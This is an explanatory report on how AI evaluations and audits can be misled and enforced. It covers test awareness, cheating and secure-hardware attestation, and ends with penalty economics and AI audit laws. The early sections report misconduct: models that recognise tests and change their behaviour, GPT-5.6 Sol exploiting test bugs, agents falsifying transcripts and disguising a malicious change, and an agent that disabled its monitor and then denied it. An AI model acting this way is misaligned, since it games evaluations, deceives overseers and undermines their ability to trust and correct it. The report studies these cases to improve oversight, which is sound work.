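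The model itself may recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a language model can pick up the ability in training without anyone intending it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use and whether they tended to do so. These can differ, because a model that seldom remarks on being tested may still be able to tell.

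*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, describes tests in which evaluators planted false labels in some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused more often when a label suggested that the evaluators were measuring dangerous hacking skills or hoped for a refusal. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer, although its chain of thought contained signs that it knew about the test. Evaluators who read only the answers would have overestimated the model's caution. Ivanov also reports that Apollo Research cited the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

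A model that suspects a test can also guess wrongly what the test is for. The news site Forkast reports that in one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Such mistakes make it harder for the model to cheat, but the measurement is still unreliable because the evaluators were observing how the model reacted to a test it had imagined.

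Records can be false even when the developer is honest. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a thorough enough alteration might leave no trace in the transcript. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes inventing results or trying to cover their tracks. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor and then denied doing so.

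An auditor has to ask what evidence the AI agents, as well as the company, could have changed. METR argues that developers should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as they would other security-critical infrastructure.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how cheating can affect a score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

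GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
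| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each choice has a flaw. The usual rule treats a model that cheated on a task as unable to do it honestly, which may be untrue. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures skill at exploiting the test. Even the first row depends on METR having noticed the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as success.

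METR considers none of the three figures robust. Because its own measurement failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions or the tone in response to their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

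METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI caught it through monitoring and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves an evaluator unable to tell whether a sharp fall in cheating means that the model behaves better or hides its cheating better. METR accepts that a test before release can't settle this, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

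### When AI reads the evidence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the transcripts because doing so by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. One investigator half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

The AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. They caught some serious mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

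The more worrying errors all favored the agents under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analyst was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as a harmless one, and the analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents had approved the change.

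The investigators found no specific case of the AI lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he expects that to change with future models.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, show why an auditor's tools should differ from the system it examines. Suppose that a system and its AI auditor each overlook a fault with probability p, and that their oversights have a correlation of ρ. Both overlook it with probability

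p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10%, both miss the fault 1% of the time when the oversights are independent and 10% of the time when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor adds nothing. The value is probably somewhere in between. In a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, both miss the fault about 5% of the time, and adding more judges would never provide the equivalent of more than 2.3 independent ones. But those judges were rating pieces of text, so the figure may not hold for audits.

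Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the system examined, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weak point. An audit by a regulator's appointee would get 0 if the auditor used the developer's own model to read the developer's unverified account of itself.

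They also applied their theory to a hypothetical company. An internal team that uses AI from the same family as the system examined, and relies on ordinary logs, would have a 5.9% chance of catching and reporting two types of fault that the system missed, and no chance with two others. An outside firm with different tools and tamper-proof records would have a 77% to 90% chance. They assumed the inputs to these calculations, so only the direction of the difference means much.

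Taking the lowest grade is useful as a warning but can be too harsh. It would give the Hugging Face investigation a 0 for using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same grade as a company that vouches for itself, although the investigation established much that nobody outside OpenAI had known. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a person who repeats an important check as independent for that check. An auditor short of time could therefore have people read the passages its main conclusions depend on, and run the rest through models from two different companies.

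### Effort moves towards what auditors measure

A developer can make an audit misleading without falsifying anything, by improving only what the auditor looks at. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that sees statistics about several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and can investigate only some of those harms closely. The developer knows how the auditor will divide its attention and directs its engineering effort accordingly.

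The paper's example has three equally large harms, but society cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. If the auditor watches all three equally, the developer reduces each by about 16%. If the auditor instead devotes 60% of its investigations to the first harm and measures it much more precisely, the developer reduces that harm by 31% and the others by only 5%. Compared with equal attention, this leaves total harm 5% lower when weighted by how much society cares about each harm, but 3% higher when unweighted.

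Favouring the worst harm was right in this case, but it leaves the people who suffer the other two harms worse off. Burnat and Davidson also show that dividing attention in proportion to harm isn't always best. They assume that the developer can't tamper with the statistics, so their model describes how an honest measurement changes behaviour.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a developer that can also misreport. The developer reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checks the figures from some of those rounds. A developer that knew which rounds the auditor would check reported honestly in those and exaggerated in the rest, so the audits found nothing. Its advantage disappeared when the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept the choice secret.

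Small samples also make exaggeration harder to detect. If the true figure is near 50%, the normal margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 10 points with 100. An auditor would notice a figure that was five points too high in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. Burnat and Davidson therefore test a rule requiring the auditor to flag any report based on too few cases. They also test a rule that a suspicious result triggers a check in every later round, but this helps only if an early check finds something. The simulations contain no data from real companies and don't estimate how often companies behave this way.

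### Running the test in secure hardware

Attestation is meant to guard against someone swapping the model, changing the test or inventing the score. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. It also uses hashes, short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single number in a model changes its hash.

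Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system that works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. The secure hardware starts a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program, so that both sides can check it before they send anything.
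3. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions and code. Neither can read the other's files. The hardware calculates the hashes of all of them.
4. The code runs the test in a sealed compartment and produces a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and the system publishes this attestation in a public log.

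A customer can later use the model in secure hardware as well. The hardware compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model. This also protects against honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic language.

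| | Secure hardware | Same type of processor, unprotected | Graphics processor (GPU), unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as running the unprotected version on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The protection roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times, but this compares the unprotected version on ordinary processors with the unprotected version on a GPU.

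A thousand attacks with 1,000-token replies would still cost only about $58, a tiny fraction of the price of even an AAL-1 audit. Speed and model size are bigger obstacles. A 1,000-token reply took about nine minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected only about a fivefold overhead on GPUs with secure hardware, but at the time those GPUs couldn't protect a model spread across several of them, as the largest models are.

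The lower score in the first column also matters because it belongs to the compressed model. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full model, but not that the two are equally safe. Developers would also need a new attestation after every update, since any change to the weights produces a new hash.

An attestation proves that a particular model, given particular questions, got a particular score. The proof depends on the security of the hardware that runs the test. Researchers have broken into this kind of hardware before, and the prototype required everyone to trust Amazon, which supplied the hardware. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

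An evaluation can mislead even when the attestation hardware works. The questions may be too easy, or the model may recognise them as a test. Attested equipment would have certified the low readings in Volkswagen's laboratory tests, because the cars did emit less while being tested. Customers also can't confirm that the attested model is the one answering them if the developer serves them from computers without attestation hardware.

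### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a claim is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In an AI evaluation, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, which works much like a hash. The auditor then sends the questions, and the developer runs the model on its own computers and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. Nobody has to trust a hardware maker, because the proof doesn't depend on a chip's signature.

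Such a proof turns the whole calculation into equations between polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 5x. Two different polynomials of degree one million can be equal at no more than a million points. If the check uses a point chosen at random from 10^30, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most one in 10^24. A few random checks can therefore replace repeating billions of steps, and random masking keeps the values at those points from revealing the weights.

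Creating the proof takes the most computation. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token, and the proof has to cover all of them. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which was already about 100 times slower than a GPU. For now, this limits the approach to small models or a few replies.

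The developer normally has to see the questions to run the model, whereas secure hardware can hide them. The auditor must therefore wait for the commitment before sending them, or the developer could train the model on them first. The auditor also can't safely reuse the questions. Like an attestation, the proof can't show that the test was meaningful, and it covers only the replies the developer chose to prove. An auditor could partly fix this by choosing a few replies customers have already received and asking for proofs of those.

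### Inspections, logs and people

Older methods can address some of the doubts that cryptography leaves open. A check is most useful when it makes evidence much harder to fake without adding much work to the audit.

| Check | What faking would require | What it costs the auditor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | Keeping up the pretence all the time | Staff on call and a right of entry | What happens elsewhere |
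| Log kept by an outsider | Falsifying records before they reach the log | Little, once it is running | Whether the original entries were true |
| Staff interviews | Several people telling the same false story | A few days, mostly of staff time | What the staff don't know |
| Protected whistleblowing | Silence from everyone who knows | Little, but nobody can schedule it | Whether silence means there is no problem |
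| Cross-check between sources | Altering separate records so that they still agree | Access to both and time to compare them | Errors that both share |
| Attestation | Breaking the hardware or corrupting its maker | About 48 times the computing cost in one prototype | Whether the test matters and the model is in use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Breaking the mathematics | Far more computing still | The same |

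**Surprise inspections.** If an auditor visits in four months of the year and the developer knows which four, it can misbehave freely in the other eight. If the auditor picks the months at random and keeps them secret, a developer that misbehaves in one month escapes detection 67% of the time, but one that misbehaves in six months escapes only 3% of the time. Secrecy costs almost nothing compared with the visits themselves, but it is much better at exposing persistent deception than a single lapse. Auditors also can't arrive unannounced if they need the developer to arrange passes and accounts for them.

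**Independent logs.** If a developer sends the hash of each record to an outside body as soon as it creates the record, nobody can change the record later without leaving a mismatch. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank such logs above ordinary company records but below attestation, because a developer or an agent could still invent an entry before sending it. A log can also be genuine but incomplete, since a signature can be valid even if it covers only half a file. They cite a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of each page. They want every record to state what it covers, what it leaves out, and whether the reading finished.

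**Staff.** Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things an attestation would omit, such as a second system, a discarded test or an unwritten instruction. They work better when a deception requires more people. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 86% with three people and 36% with 20. Fear of dismissal lowers that 5%, as do rules like OpenAI's on contact between staff and assessors. Neither interviews nor whistleblowers help when an AI agent has altered the records and no human knows.

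The West Virginia researchers cross-checked laboratory results against road results, and the Hugging Face investigators cross-checked messages against transcripts. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) applies a similar check to AI agents that do machine-learning work and could raise their score by interfering with the scoring. It recalculates the score with a clean copy of the code and compares the result with the score that the agent saw. The recalculation takes little computation, and an agent would have to corrupt both copies to get past it.

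A cross-check adds more when someone other than the developer holds one of the two records. If both are on the developer's computers, one person or agent with enough access could change both to match. Records held by a cloud provider, a customer or a company that the agents contacted would be much harder to alter. Auditors could ask for such records routinely, even when nobody suspects fraud, so that the request doesn't imply an accusation.

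## How audit findings are enforced

If an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests instead of the advertised 99%, the report doesn't stop the developer from selling the model. For the finding to matter, a reader has to refuse to buy, demand a refund, raise a price, go to court or order a halt. The auditor makes this easier by establishing the breach once for everyone, but someone still needs the right to act and a reason to do so.

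### How lenders respond to a bad audit

Lenders and borrowers usually agree on the consequences of audit findings before signing a loan. A typical loan contract requires the borrower to deliver audited accounts every year and to keep its debts below some multiple of its earnings. If the accounts show that it has exceeded the limit, the lender can charge more interest, refuse further credit or demand early repayment. On a loan of $1 billion, one extra percentage point of interest costs the borrower $10 million a year.

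An accountant who disagrees with part of the accounts, or can't check it, gives a "qualified" opinion that explains the problem. Some loan contracts treat a qualified opinion as a default. A stock exchange can also remove a company that fails to file acceptable audited accounts, which makes its shares much harder to sell.

The bank wants to act because its own money is at risk, and under the contract it doesn't have to prove in court how much harm the breach caused. But banks often waive a breach when they want to keep the customer or think a penalty would bankrupt it.

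AI customers rarely have as much leverage as a bank. Suppose that 40 hospitals each lose $0.3 million because the safeguards are worse than advertised, and that a lawsuit costs $2 million. No hospital would sue alone, although together they have lost $12 million. If each contract promised a $0.3 million refund whenever an agreed auditor found that the safeguards' rate was below 99%, the developer would owe the $12 million without each hospital having to prove harm.

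### Which reports to check

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied lenders who can find out how a business did only by paying to check. In his theory, called costly state verification, the "state" is how things turned out. Checking every borrower would be wasteful, so the borrower's own report determines whether the lender checks.

Suppose a business owes $110 million and is equally likely to end the year with $60 million, $120 million or $180 million. If it repays in full, the lender doesn't check, because the payment is the same whether the business made $120 million or $180 million. If it claims that it can't pay, the lender checks and takes whatever money it has. The owner therefore gains nothing by pretending to be poor, and the lender checks only one year in three on average. Townsend used this reasoning to explain why so many loans require a fixed payment, with the lender inspecting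 the business only after a default.

Unlike borrowers, AI developers gain from reporting good news rather than bad. A rule based on Townsend's reasoning would therefore have auditors check the most impressive safety claims, especially those a developer uses to justify a release. If auditors came only after a developer reported an accident, the developer could avoid audits by not reporting accidents.

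*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) builds on this theory. An authority announces how likely it is to audit each kind of report, and people then decide whether to lie. A liar's expected gain is the value of the lie minus the penalty times the chance of an audit. To remove that gain, the chance of an audit must be at least the value of the lie divided by the penalty.

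For example, suppose falsely claiming a 95% block rate is worth $10 million to a developer, falsely claiming 99% is worth $40 million, and the penalty for either is $50 million. To remove the incentive to lie, the authority would have to audit 20% of the 95% claims and 80% of the 99% claims. If it audited only the 99% claims, dishonest developers would switch to claiming 95%, because in the model everyone who lies chooses whichever false report pays best under the announced audit rates.

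Das and colleagues found that higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the authority worse off. Under their assumptions, the authority also gains nothing by seeing the reports before it sets its audit rates. Their model is better suited to benefit claims or tax returns, where there are many people to audit, than to a market with a handful of frontier developers. They also assume that an audit always exposes a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the gain from lying, neither of which can safely be assumed in AI.

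### How large the penalty must be

A developer that cares only about money complies with a rule when

a × d × F ≥ G

Here a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the audit detects a breach, F is the penalty, and G is the developer's gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing its model early. Suppose also that an audit is certain (a = 1). If the auditor has an 80% chance of discovering the skipped test, the penalty must be at least $50 million / 0.8, or $62.5 million, to deter the developer. If curated or faked evidence cuts that chance to 20%, the penalty must be at least $250 million.

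This assumes that every breach auditors find leads to a penalty. If the authorities pursue only half of them, the required penalties double to $125 million and $500 million.

If auditors also falsely accuse compliant developers with probability f, those developers can expect to pay a × f × F, so the condition becomes a × (d − f) × F ≥ G. With a 10% rate of false accusations, the penalty must be about $71 million when d is 0.8 and $500 million when d is 0.2. If auditors accuse compliant and noncompliant developers equally often, no fine will deter violations.

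The table shows the largest gain that the maximum fine would deter if an audit were certain and every discovery led to that fine. Actual fines are often far smaller. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the company in the last row is invented.

| Maximum fine for one breach | Gain deterred if d = 0.8 | Gain deterred if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
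| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting 30 days: $30 million | $24 million | $6 million |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting a year: $365 million | $292 million | $73 million |
| EU AI Act, company with sales of $50 billion: $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $300 million |

Total fines depend on how a court counts violations. In Illinois, they could reach $62.5 million only if the court found 22 separate violations, and $250 million only if it found 84. A public finding can also drive away customers and staff, but a $1 million fine alone would do little to deter a developer that expects to earn $50 million from a breach.

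The EU's fines are large enough to deter the $50 million breach even if an audit is not certain to happen. For the company in the table, an audit probability of about 4% would be enough if d is 0.8, or 17% if d is 0.2.

### Illinois and its yearly audits

Without a legal requirement, a developer can refuse an audit or offer poor terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that changing this would take legal mandates.

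Illinois has passed the first such mandate in the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, companies that develop such models and have yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and checks whether it has met the act's safety and transparency requirements, which include following its own published safety framework.

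The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular opinion outright, but the auditor may still want to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year.

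The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The act doesn't require the auditor to send the full report to the state, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue with only the copy the developer redacted.

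The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer fails to follow its framework, skips the audit, hides a serious incident or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. A critical report is not a violation in itself, but the audit should make violations easier to prove. The act does not give customers or victims a right to sue.

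The developer also writes the framework that the auditor uses to judge it. A promise to do "appropriate testing" is harder to break, and harder to check, than a promise to run 20 named tests before every release. Fines for broken promises therefore give developers a reason to promise less, unless customers or regulators insist on detail.

### New York, California and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53, already in force, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires independent audits. A first violation can cost up to $1 million in either state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets covered employees sue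 a developer that punishes them for whistleblowing.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to get an audit. Auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. They can't assign someone to audit work that person was materially responsible for at the client within the past 12 months. A second, voluntary level gives some organisations a state credential.

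Under one of the laws, an audit can help a developer limit its liability for harm. Because this rewards a good audit but doesn't punish a bad one, it appeals most to developers that expect to pass. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, but Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

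The software industry's trade association opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws. California does require audits for one narrower purpose. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that operators of companion chatbots will need independent child safety audits.

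Under the EU AI Act, a notified body has to approve some high-risk products, such as many medical devices that use AI, before the company can sell them. Refusing approval is a powerful penalty because it blocks all European sales of the product without a lawsuit. But most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, need only the company's own assessment. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

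General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't need a notified body's approval. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the act allows them to do the testing themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies with the act.

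The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The EU has stronger penalties than Illinois but does not guarantee a yearly audit of these models.

### Proposals in Congress

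The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would connect findings to consequences more directly than any of the American laws. Large developers would need a yearly audit much like Illinois's. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company had kept its promises and whether its safeguards were good enough.

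A finding would then go through these steps:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. The developer sends the Commerce Department a summary of the findings, with that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

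If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the development, sale or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order would last 90 days. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

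Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time would stop the developer from softening it before the government reads it. A developer that denied the verifier access could be fined $1 million a day, so refusal would no longer be a cheap way to hide a bad result. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

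Ordinary defects would be harder to correct. The bill would fine a developer that fails to answer the verifier or misrepresents what it has done, but it sets no specific fine for openly rejecting a recommendation. The Commerce Department might fill this gap through regulations. Otherwise, a developer could leave a serious weakness unrepaired despite several critical reports, as long as the weakness didn't threaten an imminent catastrophe.

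The bill is still in committee. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits, which could block Illinois's requirement. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that the full text had not yet been published. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

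A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would make government testing a condition of release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in November. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. Because delay costs the developer money, it would have a strong reason to cooperate. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

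Large penalties don't help if the law doesn't cover the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would allow fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured tests. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test of an unreleased model.

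### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

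The board committee is the most useful body for enforcing audit findings. Directors can delay a release or dismiss an executive without waiting for a court, and an auditor that reports to them depends less on the managers it criticises. But directors answer to the company's owners, who may profit from a breach.

The accord creates no legal penalty, so F is zero apart from damage to a company's reputation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now, a company can choose a narrow audit or ignore the findings without breaking any rule.

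### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

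For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might believe that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is true.

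Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected people from each group at more than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or not published their audits. Dye's model of selective disclosure predicts that published results will be mostly favorable.

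In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but had received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

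If all 17 cases were real violations, the city detected about 6% of them. At that rate, an employer could expect to pay only about $88 per violation, even if every detection led to the highest fine. Complaints were also a poor way to find violations, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software ranked the applications.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem because revenue and computing power are easier to check than how much a manager relied on a piece of software. The state will also publish a list of registered large developers, so if one of them publishes no audit after the deadline, outsiders will have good reason to suspect a violation. Someone still has to read the reports and bring cases, and the attorney general's office may not have many AI specialists.

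### Governments and insurers as enforcers

A government that buys AI can punish a developer for a bad finding by switching to another supplier. If a developer earns a 20% profit on a contract worth $300 million a year, losing the contract costs it $60 million a year. That is close to the $62.5 million needed in the earlier example, and 60 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. The government could also hold back part of each payment until an auditor confirms a repair, which is easier than cancelling the whole contract.

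Even in its original form, the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for the AI their governments buy. Congress is considering similar limits on federal purchases. MeriTalk describes one bill that would keep openly downloadable Chinese models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That bill excludes models by country of origin, but a purchasing rule could instead exclude any model that lacks a recent audit or has an unrepaired fault.

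A government's threat to stop buying a product works only if it can manage without that product. An agency that has built its work around one model may find that switching costs more than tolerating the fault, and there are few other frontier developers. Publishing a rule before the purchase would help, because officials would then find it harder to excuse a favoured supplier. Procurement also does nothing about developers that don't sell to governments, or about dangerous models that a company uses only internally.

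Insurers can raise a premium or refuse cover without going to court. But if the breach added half a percentage point of risk to the $1 billion policy described earlier, the fair premium would rise by only $5 million, a tenth of what the developer gains from the breach. Refusing cover would hurt the developer much more if customers or the law required it to be insured.

### Agreements between rivals

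Developers can also enforce a safety agreement against each other. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that after signing the accord, Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals have the expertise to understand an audit and a motive to expose cheating, but they also have a motive to exaggerate it. An auditor they all trust could settle the facts without revealing any company's secrets to the others.

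If one developer breaks the agreement, the usual punishment is for the others to stop keeping it. Suppose each developer gains $20 million a year from its rivals' restraint, and one of them can make $50 million by cheating. If the chance of detection is 80%, getting caught must cost that developer at least $62.5 million to deter it, which is just over three years of its rivals' restraint. If the chance is 20%, the loss must be at least $250 million, or 12.5 years of restraint, and few developers plan that far ahead. The punishment also harms the public, because more companies drop their safety measures. A fine or a payment from a shared deposit would be better, though the agreement would have to comply with competition law.

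Countries face the same problem, but no court can reliably fine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of those chips followed the rules and that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

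One proposal has six largely independent layers of checks. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that intercept data travelling between chips or measure things like power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one detected it.

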